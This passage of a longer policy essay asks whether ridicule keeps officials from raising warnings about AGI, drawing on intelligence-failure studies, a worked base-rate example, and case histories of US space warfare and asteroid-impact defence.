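A few people have bypassed those boards. In June 2025, DefenseScoop reports, the Army commissioned several technology executives with AI backgrounds, from companies such as Meta and Palantir, directly as lieutenant colonels in the reserves. An ordinary officer usually takes 15 to 17 years to reach that rank. The executives serve as senior advisers and have careers outside the Army, so they can probably raise AGI with much less career risk than a serving major. But their listeners have more reason to wonder whether the warning also serves the executives' business interests.

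## Studies of warnings: accurate ones dismissed, false ones believed

After a disaster, people usually find an expert who predicted it and was ignored. Scholars have studied such cases since the 1960s, and campaigners on AI now cite the pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, as Ethics Unwrapped notes in its assessment of the book. But a warning can fail for many reasons, and only some of them involve ridicule or careers.

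### Why leaders miss true warnings

The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), her explanation was that Americans didn't see the signals amid the noise. Signals are evidence of the coming attack, and noise is all the other information the same officials receive, including evidence for attacks that never come. On the morning of the raid, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California. His explanation was reasonable but wrong, and he wasn't ridiculing anyone. In a foreword excerpted on the blog SKMurphy, the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor a "supremely ordinary blunder".

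Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thinks Wohlstetter misdiagnosed the problem. Dahl argues that the government had too little specific intelligence to act on before both Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to a review of his book by the CIA historian Burkett (2017). In 2001 officials knew that something was coming but lacked the details they needed to stop it. A briefing page on AGI has the same weakness, because it describes a danger without giving the deputy secretary any immediate action to take.

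Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that intelligence failures will recur however governments reorganise, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. He attributed major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders rather than to analysts who missed the relevant data. A CIA-published review of one of his later books quotes him as saying that failures occur more often "at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence".

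Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a sensible leader can dismiss an accurate warning. That spring the army prepared for an Egyptian attack, at some expense, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought one unlikely. No attack came, which seemed to confirm his judgment. In October he again judged war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked. An official commission later recommended his removal, so reassuring people can also end a career, though usually only after a disaster.

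### Ridicule and punishment

Ridicule gets more attention in *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism chief before the 2001 attacks, and R. P. Eddy, another former White House official. They call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a "Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that people in power ignore and ridicule Cassandras, and sometimes muzzle or fire them. The Cassandras then become more strident, which puts people off further. His examples include the NASA climate scientist James Hansen. Clarke writes in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that the White House issued a gag order on Hansen over his 1988 testimony to Congress.

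This is some evidence that people who give warnings are punished for it. But the punishment came after the warning, and it doesn't show that a kinder audience would have acted. Other cases in the book involve different obstacles. Harry Markopolos took his evidence about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) six times, and Clarke thinks the lawyers there couldn't follow the mathematics.

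Every Cassandra in Clarke and Eddy's book spoke up. The book can't include officials who were too afraid to give a warning, because they left no warning to find. Clarke and Eddy list a sense of personal responsibility as one of the marks of a Cassandra, perhaps partly because people without it had stopped giving warnings or never started.

Some warners may run into trouble because of how they treat people. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports that Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence who appeared with Clarke at MIT, said many of them "have a special talent for burning bridges". Complaints of mistreatment also need checking. The American Interest (2007) repeats a remark by Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, that people who accuse their superiors of politicizing analysis are sometimes just the losers of a bureaucratic fight.

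Jones (2009), in *Constructing Cassandra*, blamed the CIA's culture for four surprises: the Cuban missile crisis, Iran's revolution, the Soviet collapse and the 2001 attacks. He thought the agency's staff were too alike, held a narrow idea of reason, preferred secrets to public information and pushed relentlessly for consensus. In each case, he wrote, the majority view prevailed over Cassandras "who were ignored or sidelined". Only those who were sidelined necessarily suffered harm to their careers.

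One of these Cassandras was John McCone, who ran the CIA. Burkett, reviewing the book that Jones and Philippe Silberzahn based on the thesis, says McCone believed that the Soviet Union would risk putting missiles in Cuba. His own experts disagreed and left the idea out of an official estimate a month before the missiles were discovered. McCone conceded that his view was a judgement of little value without hard evidence. He had no superior in the agency to fear, so this was a dispute about evidence, and even his standing as director wasn't enough to win it. Burkett finds no clear, well-documented case in the book of someone who predicted exactly what happened and could have changed the outcome. Burkett works for the agency that the book criticises, but the McCone example supports him.

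Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Warning about War*, compared warnings from analysts, diplomats, journalists and aid or human-rights groups about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and studied how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded. Several people warned about each conflict, so they could examine why some were persuasive and others weren't. They argue that this depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. They object to accounts that mostly blame leaders for refusing to listen. The giggle factor could damage an analyst's relationship with her deputy secretary, but so could an earlier forecast that proved wrong.

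### What the collections leave out

These studies start from something that went wrong, except for Dahl's book, which also examines intelligence successes. Wohlstetter chose Pearl Harbor, Jones chose four events that the CIA failed to foresee, and Meyer and colleagues chose four conflicts that did break out. Clarke says he began by noticing how often investigations after disasters found that an expert had been ignored. Such cases can show how people dismiss a true warning, but not whether they dismiss true warnings more readily than false ones.

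They also make the true warnings look clearer than they were. Meyer was puzzled by how often the press claimed that good warnings had been ignored. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes his suspicion that earlier studies had exaggerated the quality of those warnings. Three months before the genocide in Rwanda, the UN commander there sent a cable passing on an informer's claim that militias were preparing to exterminate Tutsis. He also wrote that he couldn't rule out a trap, but readers who know what followed tend to remember only the informer's claim.

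The omission of false warnings is easiest to see in finance. *Warnings* praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. *Book review* (2018) by Bayesian Investor, who picks companies for a living, replies that thousands of similarly competent people warn about one company or another. The reviewer ignores most of these warnings because the good ones are too hard to tell from the bad.

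Most of the collections also leave out successful warnings. Burkett says the public may not hear about an attack that the authorities prevented for 25 to 30 years. Stories of ridicule can also prove weaker when checked. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whom colleagues had supposedly mocked before events proved them right, and found the examples not very convincing.

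### A thousand warnings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are true. It judges them fairly well, acting on 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| | Acts on | Dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| False warnings | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 warnings the office acts on are true, or about 7%. Of the 893 it dismisses, 891 are false, so a dismissal is correct 99.8% of the time. The two true warnings it dismisses may still concern catastrophes. Investigators will then find two people whom the office ignored, and a book about them will make the office seem unable to recognize true warnings, although it acted on eight of the ten.

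Whether the office should have dismissed fewer warnings depends on how much harm a disaster would do compared with the precautions against it. Each warning it dismissed had about a 1 in 447 chance of being true, so acting on all of them would be worthwhile only if a disaster did at least 447 times as much harm as the precautions, even if the precautions always worked. Asking someone to spend an afternoon on the evidence would often meet that standard, but evacuating a city often would not. A warning of human extinction can justify some inexpensive preparation even if it is unlikely to be true, but the office can't afford an expensive response to every such warning.

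People find it difficult to judge how much a warning signal is worth. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran an experiment on how much people would pay for such signals. The results suggest that participants didn't distinguish between false alarms and missed dangers. When the danger was unlikely, they didn't adjust their offers enough as false alarms became more costly.

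Now suppose that fear of ridicule silences half of the people with warnings, whether they are right or wrong. The office hears five true warnings, acts on four and dismisses one. It misses six disasters instead of two, but investigators will find only one dismissed warning. An office that frightens its staff can therefore look better to investigators than one that listens to them. Ridicule would do some good if it mostly deterred people with weak evidence, but studies of famous people whose accurate warnings were ignored can't show whether it does.

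### Picking the true ones in advance

Clarke and Eddy know that many alarming predictions are false. They propose a template, the Cassandra Coefficient, for deciding which deserve attention. It covers four things:

- The warning, including whether the event has happened before and how outlandish it sounds.
- The decision makers, including whether anyone is clearly responsible and whether they can understand the evidence.
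- The warner, who should be a recognised expert, rely on data and have no habit of predicting disasters.
- The critics, and whether they dispute the data or just reject the warning out of hand.

Some of these criteria predict whether people will ignore a warning, and others predict whether it is true. Clarke says people giggle when he asks them about an asteroid destroying a city. People are more likely to neglect a risk they giggle at, but their giggling doesn't make an asteroid strike more likely. An office that ranked warnings higher for sounding outlandish would also promote many false ones.

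Bayesian Investor tried the template on Madoff, one of the book's cases, and concluded that it would have given the warnings about him somewhat low priority. For other warnings, such as those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the template kept producing "a firm 'maybe'".

The book's chapter on AI is about Yudkowsky. In an article on the same subject, Clarke and Eddy ask whether he is a modern Cassandra and leave the question open. They quote a programmer who said that runaway AI would be much worse than *The Terminator*, because everyone would be dead before they could organise a resistance. This describes the fear fairly, but the analyst would have trouble repeating it to her deputy secretary.

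Yudkowsky only partly fits their template. He clearly feels responsible for giving the warning, but they call him "a divisive figure", and he had no data on superintelligent systems because no such systems existed. He told them that nobody knew whether superintelligence was five years away or sixty. Geoffrey Hinton fits better because he won a Nobel prize and had no long record of predicting disasters, though who gives the warning doesn't change how real the danger is.

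Bayesian Investor thinks the chapter portrays Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but disputes its claim that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. The reviewer says fewer than half did. An official who repeated the claim to a well-informed colleague could lose credibility even if the topic carried no stigma.

### Disasters that did not happen

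Officials sometimes believe false warnings. In October 2002, according to The American Interest, US intelligence agencies stated confidently in an official estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded the next year and found no stockpiles. The warning concerned a familiar enemy and suited what the administration already believed, so nobody had to risk ridicule to give it. For an ambitious official, doubting it was probably riskier.

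Other feared disasters did not happen. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famines starting in the 1970s, but food production grew faster than population. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the public against a swine flu pandemic that never came, although later pandemic warnings proved correct when COVID-19 spread.

The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, electricity and air travel. Governments and firms spent heavily on repairs, and the new year brought mostly minor faults. Bayesian Investor lists Y2K among the failed warnings.

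Sceptics point out that countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had no serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers, or used software that its makers had already fixed. Both could be partly right, since some repairs may have prevented serious failures while others wasted money. A good comparison would match organisations with similar systems but different amounts of preparation.

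Engineers could check for faults in advance by setting a test computer's clock forward and seeing whether an unrepaired program failed. That showed whether a particular fault was real, but not how far the damage would have spread. Nobody can run an equivalent test for AGI, although tests of current systems can check parts of the argument.

Y2K also shows why successful warnings earn so little credit. An official who had pressed for repairs could look like an alarmist in January 2000 because the repairs had worked. For an analyst weighing whether to give a warning, good prevention lowers the chance that anyone will recognise she was right.

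### A fair test

To test whether ridicule causes offices to miss true warnings, researchers would need a record of every warning those offices receive, scored before anyone knows the outcome. Dahl's book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012, which lets researchers compare failures with successes. But because it lists plots rather than warnings, it omits alarms about plots that never existed.

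The record of each warning would need to include the predicted event, a deadline and a probability. Clarke told his MIT audience that seas "could" rise by six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075. A much smaller rise wouldn't prove him wrong, because he gave no probability. Raters would also score the evidence, the warner's standing and how strange the warning sounded, and note how colleagues reacted. Researchers could then check whether offices had dismissed strange warnings more often than ordinary ones with equally good evidence, and whether they had promoted the people who gave the strange ones more slowly.

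If 1% of warnings are true, researchers would need about 10,000 to get 100 true ones, so the study would take many agencies and probably many years. Researchers would need a separate way to measure how often officials stay silent. Officials could submit warnings anonymously as well as through their superiors, and a subject that appeared mostly in the anonymous warnings might well be stigmatized.

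Clarke and Eddy want a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President that would look for neglected threats. The office could also keep such a record. Bayesian Investor thinks it would be cheap enough to try but has little hope that it would make much difference. It would need to record what people did about each warning, because otherwise it would count every successful precaution as a false alarm.

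## Case history: space warfare from "Star Wars" to the Space Force

Nobody kept a similar record of warnings about war in space, but US officers and politicians have been discussing the subject in public, or carefully avoiding it, since the 1980s. "Star Wars" and the founding of the Space Force were both widely mocked, and for much of the time between them, officers avoided saying that anyone might fight over satellites. There is only weak evidence that the mockery caused this silence.

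### A speech and a nickname

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked Americans to imagine a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they landed. He urged scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but admitted that this might not happen before the end of the century. The next day, Senator Edward Kennedy accused him of "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars*.

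Reagan hadn't said what kind of weapon would do the job. Kennedy's phrase, taken from a hugely popular 1977 film, gave people something to picture. In *Where do we get ‘Star Wars?’*, Army historian Lang (2007) traces the nickname to a Washington Post report that quoted Kennedy. She adds that people mocked the programme as science fiction almost at once. It also had no official name to compete with the nickname until the spring of 1984, when it became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Motherboard's *Obama denied the Death Star but he still funds Star Wars* notes that some of Reagan's supporters liked the nickname and used it themselves.

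The joke lasted for decades but didn't stop the programme. The historian George Herring, quoted in Dickinson College's *Star Wars* (2020), writes that many experts dismissed the idea as wildly impractical but that it appealed to the public. By the end of the century, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on the programme without producing a working system, according to the notes to Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) on a George Mason University website.

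The speech seems to have reversed the risk inside the government. A Pentagon official in 1984 probably risked more by ridiculing a missile shield than by proposing one. One of Reagan's senior officials recalls in a memoir, excerpted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, that what had seemed "outlandish" became the agenda for debate. The official also came to believe that none of the senior people who knew about the proposal in advance, including the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had really thought it through.

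### The serious objections

People laughed at Reagan's proposed missile shield, but they took the threat of Soviet missiles seriously. Many critics also gave sound reasons to doubt the shield.

One objection was that a shield against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect. If the Soviet Union had fired 8,000 warheads and the shield had stopped 95% of them, 400 would still have landed. Another was that if a new warhead or decoy costs less than stopping it, the attacker can always stay ahead. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, accepted this cost comparison as a fair test in 1985. That year the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought nobody could trust software whose first realistic test would be a nuclear war. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel found that lasers and other beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement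 in power and beam quality before they deserved serious consideration.

The strategic objection was that even a leaky shield could reasonably have made Soviet leaders worry that an American first strike had become more tempting. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, granted that the threat of retaliation had helped to prevent nuclear war for more than three decades. If a first strike had left the Soviet Union with only 300 warheads, a shield that stopped 95% of them would have let through about 15. The historian E. P. Thompson went further and called the scheme immoral, according to The Nation's *March 23, 1983* (2015).

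Although the nickname "Star Wars" was an unfair argument against Reagan's original goal, events mostly supported the goal's critics. By the late 1980s the programme had turned from exotic beams to small orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. Interest declined after the Cold War, and later administrations settled for more limited missile defences, according to Berman (2021), although some of the weapons scientists turned to asteroids as a new target.

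### What officers could not say

An attack on satellites was much less fanciful. In the 1980s an American F-15 fighter fired five missiles into space, one of which destroyed a US satellite. In January 2001 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor" and said the military might eventually need a separate corps for space. Roll Call's *America's Top Threats in Space Are Lasers and Nukes* (2014) said the threats had hardly changed since the commission's report.

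In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, leaving about 3,000 pieces of debris in orbit. In CBS News' *The Battle Above* (2015), Gen. John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, called the test "a significant wakeup call to our entire military". In May 2013 China launched something that may have reached 30,000 kilometres, fairly close to the orbit where the United States keeps its missile-warning satellites. China said the launch was a science experiment.

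For years after China's 2007 test, though, US commanders seldom spoke openly about war in space. Gen. John Raymond, who led the newly revived US Space Command, discussed using "space" and "warfighting" in the same sentence in CSIS's *A Conversation with General Raymond*, recorded in late 2019. "It used to be you couldn't say that in public," he said. In Mitchell Institute's *Advice for President Trump's Team* (2025), retired Gen. Kevin Chilton, who was running Air Force Space Command at the time of the test, recalled a time "before we were even allowed to speak about threats" to satellites.

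Both men were looking back on a change they had wanted, and neither described anyone being punished or laughed at. "Couldn't say" and "allowed" suggest a rule, and the government had reasons for one. Grant (2015) describes official statements as breaking with Cold War prohibitions on the use of force in space. American diplomats wanted other countries to leave satellites alone, and talk of fighting over them could have encouraged an arms race. Much of the subject was also secret. When a CBS reporter asked Hyten whether manoeuvring and jamming were all the United States could do to fight in space, he said they weren't, but that he couldn't say more.

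Jennifer Reeves, a former space operator on the same Mitchell Institute panel as Chilton, remembered policy stopping her colleagues from planning what they thought was necessary. She also recalled that no one she met from the other services imagined wars would involve fighting in space. In a 2018 interview published by U.S. Strategic Command, Hyten said that five years earlier there had been "very little understanding" of the threat in Washington. So the officers who kept quiet faced both a rule against speaking and an audience that hadn't thought about the subject. Ridicule may have contributed, but those two obstacles are enough to explain their silence.

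A Chinese case shows that breaking such a rule doesn't have to ruin a career. In 2009 Gen. Xu Qiliang, who commanded China's air force, called the militarisation of space a "historic inevitability", then retracted the remark after his superiors criticised it. He later became a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Grant takes the promotion as a sign that Xu's superiors hadn't really minded. They may have agreed with him but objected to his saying it in public.

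### Permission in 2015

American officials quickly changed how they talked about space warfare in 2015, and civilian leaders were among the first to do so. President Obama's National Security Strategy, published that February, promised to "deter and defeat efforts to attack our space systems". In April the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, told the annual Space Symposium that the service had to prepare for conflict that might extend into space. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, spoke at a classified session of the same meeting, and SpaceNews reports that many attendees described his speech as a "call to arms".

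In a television interview broadcast on the evening of Sunday 26 April, Hyten said that the United States had a right of self-defence in space and would make sure it could use it. This was a striking thing for a serving general to say on television, but he had plenty of political cover. His president, his service's civilian head and the Pentagon's second most senior official had all said something similar. The Pentagon was also planning to spend an extra $5 billion over five years on protecting satellites.

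Other officers soon followed, though cautiously. In *33rd Space Symposium* (2017), Brig. Gen. Shaw argued that space was "cool" but not special, so human conflict would reach it as it had reached the sea. He called this view a little "heretical" because it contradicted a revered speech by President Kennedy. He also volunteered to be sheriff of a colony on Mars and joked that his Air Force career was over. He was later promoted twice more and became deputy commander of US Space Command.

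That same week, Raymond told a reporter that space was "a warfighting domain just like air, land and sea", but added that nobody would win a war there, according to Breaking Defense's *War In Space ‘Not A Fight Anybody Wins’*. A year later another general, Joseph Guastella, said in the Mitchell Institute's *Space as a Warfighting Domain* (2018) that space operators were now war fighters. He then assured his audience that he wasn't advocating a war in space, a disclaimer an admiral wouldn't have needed to make about the sea after calling sailors war fighters.

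Hyten became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Raymond became the first head of the Space Force. But they had spoken after their superiors signalled approval, so their careers don't show what would have happened to an officer who said the same things in 2008.

### The Space Force

In 2017 Reps. Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, proposed a separate Space Corps within the Department of the Air Force, and the House approved it. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis objected that it would add bureaucracy when he was trying to reduce overheads, and Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson said it would put more boxes on the organisation chart and cost more money. Congress dropped the idea that year.

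This was disagreement mixed with some self-interest, since the Air Force stood to lose people and money. Breaking Defense reported rumours that its leaders had rushed to create a new three-star post for space to head off Rogers's plan. Raymond, whose own service opposed the plan, said he agreed with "the majority of the vision". Criticising the existing arrangements apparently carried some risk too. At a 2016 House hearing, a lawmaker commended witnesses for having the courage to discuss how the government organised military space.

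The Pentagon's position changed after President Trump took up the idea. In March 2018 he told marines in San Diego that he had not been really serious when he first suggested a "Space Force", but then decided it was a great idea. In June he ordered the Pentagon to create one, and on 20 December 2019 he signed the law establishing it.

The jokes began almost immediately. In January 2020 the new service showed a camouflage uniform, and people asked what it was meant to blend into. The Space Force replied that it was saving money by using existing uniforms and that its members worked on the ground. Its emblem reminded many people of *Star Trek*. In May Netflix released *Space Force*, a comedy with Steve Carell as the general in charge, and Raymond joked that Carell needed a haircut. In December the service named its members Guardians, after a 1983 motto of Air Force Space Command, but most people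 thought of the superhero film *Guardians of the Galaxy*.

In February 2021 a reporter asked Jen Psaki, President Biden's press secretary, whether the new administration would keep the Space Force. "Wow. Space Force. It's the plane of today," she said, comparing the question to an earlier one about the colour of the president's aircraft. Rogers demanded an apology. The next day Psaki said the Space Force had the administration's full support and that Biden wouldn't revisit the decision to create it.

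Her first answer is a good example of the giggle factor, but she was laughing at an institution that many people associated with Trump. By then both parties accepted that China could attack satellites. A president's support can therefore protect an idea inside the government while making it look partisan from outside. The damage here was small because the service already existed in law and had bipartisan support in Congress.

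The ridicule doesn't seem to have deterred recruits either. Raymond told the Council on Foreign Relations in about 2021 that 118 Air Force Academy graduates, including a Rhodes Scholar, had just joined the Space Force, whereas 30 had gone into space work two years earlier. The number partly reflects how many places the new service offered, but he also said that more people wanted to join than there were positions.

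### From "fires" to "weapons"

Even after the Space Force was created, officers were careful about how they discussed weapons in orbit. In August 2024 Gen. Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, asked for "space fires", which Air & Space Forces Magazine explained as systems that could destroy, disrupt or degrade an adversary's satellites. In April 2025 he dropped the euphemism, saying, "And what do we call these? We call these weapons." Breaking Defense's *Time for Space Force to ‘clearly say’ it needs ‘weapons in space’* (2025), which reported the remark, suggested that he might have finally broken a decades-old taboo. Whiting recalled that people had once considered weapons in space inconceivable.

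He again had political cover, because less than three months earlier Trump had ordered work on the missile shield he later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. The shield revives much of Reagan's plan, and the old objections about cost and decoys remain. In May 2025 Trump put the price at $175 billion. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

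Officers could now discuss weapons, but some venues had become risky. In July 2025 the Pentagon ordered senior officers not to attend the Aspen Security Forum, which it accused of promoting "globalism". According to The Washington Times (2025), a retired general replaced Whiting at the last minute and praised Golden Dome.

Funding lagged behind the change in language. On the 2025 Mitchell Institute panel, retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula said the Space Force received only about 3.5% of the defence budget and that its budget had effectively been cut by 5–6% that year. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested about $40 billion for the service, up from roughly $29 billion, with about a third of it to come through a separate budget law. But the request included no money to make satellites more manoeuvrable, which Whiting had long wanted.

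By 2026, officers spoke bluntly about threats in space. Gen. Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, told The Washington Times (2026) that he no longer spoke of "emerging threats" because the threats were already in orbit. In August, Whiting said that US forces needed to be able to destroy enemy space systems as well as jam them (Breaking Defense, *Joint force needs kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for space war*, 2026).

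### What made the subject speakable

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Date | What officers said in public afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China destroys a satellite | January 2007 | Little change for about eight years |
| Obama's strategy and speeches by Pentagon civilians | February–April 2015 | Hyten discusses conflict in space on television within weeks |
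| Trump backs a Space Force | March 2018 | Raymond uses "warfighting domain" in every speech by late 2019, but had used it in 2017 |
| Congress creates a separate service | December 2019 | Officers mostly avoid "weapons" in orbit for five more years |
| Trump orders a missile shield with interceptors in space | January 2025 | Whiting openly calls for weapons in April |

Senior approval fits the timing best, since officers became noticeably more open within months of receiving it in both 2015 and 2025. The Chinese test probably mattered too, because it gave officers something to cite that nobody could dismiss as a film plot. Raymond was still citing it in 2017. China's high launch of 2013 may also have prompted the civilians to speak, in which case it helped bring about their approval.

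A separate service came too late to explain the first change, but it has probably done more for careers. Space officers now have their own chief and promotion boards, which is close to what Rosen's theory recommends. An officer who specialises in defending satellites no longer depends on a board of pilots for promotion. Raymond said in Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with General John W. “Jay” Raymond* that independence had also given space officers a stronger voice on budgets and among the Joint Chiefs.

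Habit is harder to measure. Raymond said in 2019 that the phrase about a warfighting domain "rolls off our lips really easily", and people do get used to words. But another official, Hammett, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, said the service was still working out how to discuss more of its work publicly. Chilton has argued that secret weapons can't deter anyone, which gave commanders who already had permission to speak a military reason to do so. An analyst worried about AGI has no equivalent reason, because her briefing wouldn't deter an AI system that escapes human control.

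## Case history: asteroid impact and computer attack

Much of the public first learned about asteroid impact and computer attack from films, but officials eventually came to treat both threats as ordinary work. Asteroid researchers complained for years that people laughed at them, while those who warned about computer attack were more often accused of exaggerating.

### Where the phrase came from

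People were talking about a "giggle factor" in asteroid policy by the early 1990s, but it isn't clear who coined the term. An early printed use is in "The Lesson of Grand Forks", a chapter in a 1994 book on the impact hazard. According to excerpts in Cosmic Tusk's *Adults in Charge?*, the chapter warned that anyone who wanted governments to spend serious money on the hazard had to overcome "what has been called" the giggle factor, so the phrase predates the chapter. Morrison's *Asteroid and Comet Impact Hazard* lists the chapter under Robert Park, a physicist; Lori Garver, who later became NASA's second-in-command; and Terry Dawson, who worked for the House science committee.

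Park, Garver and Dawson treated laughter as one obstacle among several. Congress wasn't getting letters from people whose relatives had been killed by an asteroid, and even members who accepted the risk felt no urgency. The chapter's title refers to a missile-defence site in North Dakota that became operational in 1975 and closed the same year. They concluded that societies won't keep paying for a defence against a rare and unpredictable threat, which could be true even if nobody laughed at the threat.

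By 2000 the phrase "giggle factor" was familiar. The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* defined it as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings. In *Planetary Defense*, France (2000) complained that even the keenest supporters of planetary defense chuckled about it, though nobody would chuckle about epidemics or genocide. France was an Air Force lieutenant colonel at the time and later headed the astronautics department at the Air Force Academy, so writing about the subject doesn't seem to have ruined his career.

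### Ridicule and other reasons for neglect

One story suggests that ridicule of an official can hurt a subordinate. In about 1990, Vice President Dan Quayle, whom the press already mocked, told a meeting of aerospace engineers that he was worried about asteroid impacts. Columnists and humorists made fun of him. Chapman (1998) writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that he had heard Quayle then became angry with Pete Worden, the staff member who had arranged the speech. This is hearsay, although Chapman is an astronomer who took part in many of the events he describes. The analyst could face the same problem if her deputy secretary repeated her page on AGI in public and people laughed at him.

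Worden, an Air Force officer, kept raising the subject of asteroids and became a brigadier general. When he testified to Congress about them in 2002, he was giving only his personal views, according to the hearing charter printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003). He complained that people told him to concentrate on more immediate threats than one that "only hits every 50million years", according to spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002). That objection was about priorities, and he could answer it by pointing out that smaller asteroids strike far more often.

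NASA was reluctant to take up asteroid impacts. In 1990 the House science committee, prompted by George Brown, who became its chairman the next year, told the agency to hold two workshops, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them. The committee called the chance of a large impact extremely small but said it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". NASA held the workshops, sent Congress brief reports in 1993, printed few copies and issued no press releases. It had reportedly found $1.5 million for asteroid searches, but less than $500,000 was left by the time it handed out the money.

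Chapman attributes this partly to the giggle factor, but he also reports that Wesley Huntress, the NASA official in charge, saw the searches as competing with the basic research he preferred. Huntress might have been just as unenthusiastic if no one had ridiculed the asteroid threat.

In 1981 a NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, concluded that impacts posed a small but real risk to civilisation. Its members drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected that NASA had suppressed it because it discussed using nuclear explosives in space. Chapman interviewed the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, some of the members and the responsible NASA official, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Someone looking for evidence of stigma could easily have counted the missing report as an example.

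### Weapons in search of a target

The 1992 workshop on deflecting asteroids, held at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, did much harm to the subject's reputation. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood were prominent participants. Both had promoted Reagan's missile shield. Wood argued that very small asteroids were a great danger, and many of the talks proposed shooting them down with technology designed for the shield. Chapman says asteroids that small burn up harmlessly, and he asked the organisers to leave his name off the report. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb.

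Reporters became more suspicious because the organisers had kept them out. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Some people also suspected astronomers of wanting money for telescopes. Sagan and Ostro (1994) worried instead that a "madman" could use asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid into the Earth.

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, argues in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that the astronomers' own storytelling drew them towards the weapons scientists. In her account, they presented asteroids through stories in which technology saves the world, much as science fiction does. Such stories end with somebody destroying or diverting the asteroid, and weapons scientists could provide that ending. She thinks the astronomers' work therefore helped make war in space seem legitimate, even though many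 of them disliked the idea.

NASA's detection workshop did borrow from science fiction, naming its proposed search "Spaceguard" after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. But the astronomers who ran the workshop asked only for telescopes, and at Los Alamos Chapman and his colleague David Morrison told the weapons scientists that they were worrying about the wrong asteroids. The two groups had practical reasons to meet, since few people other than the weapons scientists knew how to deliver a nuclear explosive to an asteroid, and the Air Force had excellent telescopes. By mid-1998, an Air Force-funded programme was making more than half of the world's near-Earth object discoveries. Officials who raise AGI have a similar difficulty, because many of the people who know most about it work for companies that sell AI.

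### How the laughter faded

The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues made the danger of asteroid impacts a more respectable subject in 1980. They had found a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare on the Earth's surface but common in asteroids, and proposed that an impact 65 million years ago had killed the dinosaurs. This gave the hazard a precedent, but few people considered what it meant for the present. When Chapman and Morrison offered a talk on the modern hazard to a 1988 conference about mass extinctions, the organisers at first rejected it, partly because they thought it would distort discussion of the past. A poll in early 1993 found that only 25% of the public had heard of the hazard.

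In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving dark spots as large as the Earth that people could see through small telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragments had struck. According to *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999), the House science committee wanted a catalogue, within ten years, of all comets and asteroids wider than a kilometre whose orbits cross the Earth's. NASA quietly sent over the plan in August 1995 but recommended against starting the survey because money was tight. Congress held no hearings on the plan, and the survey went unfunded.

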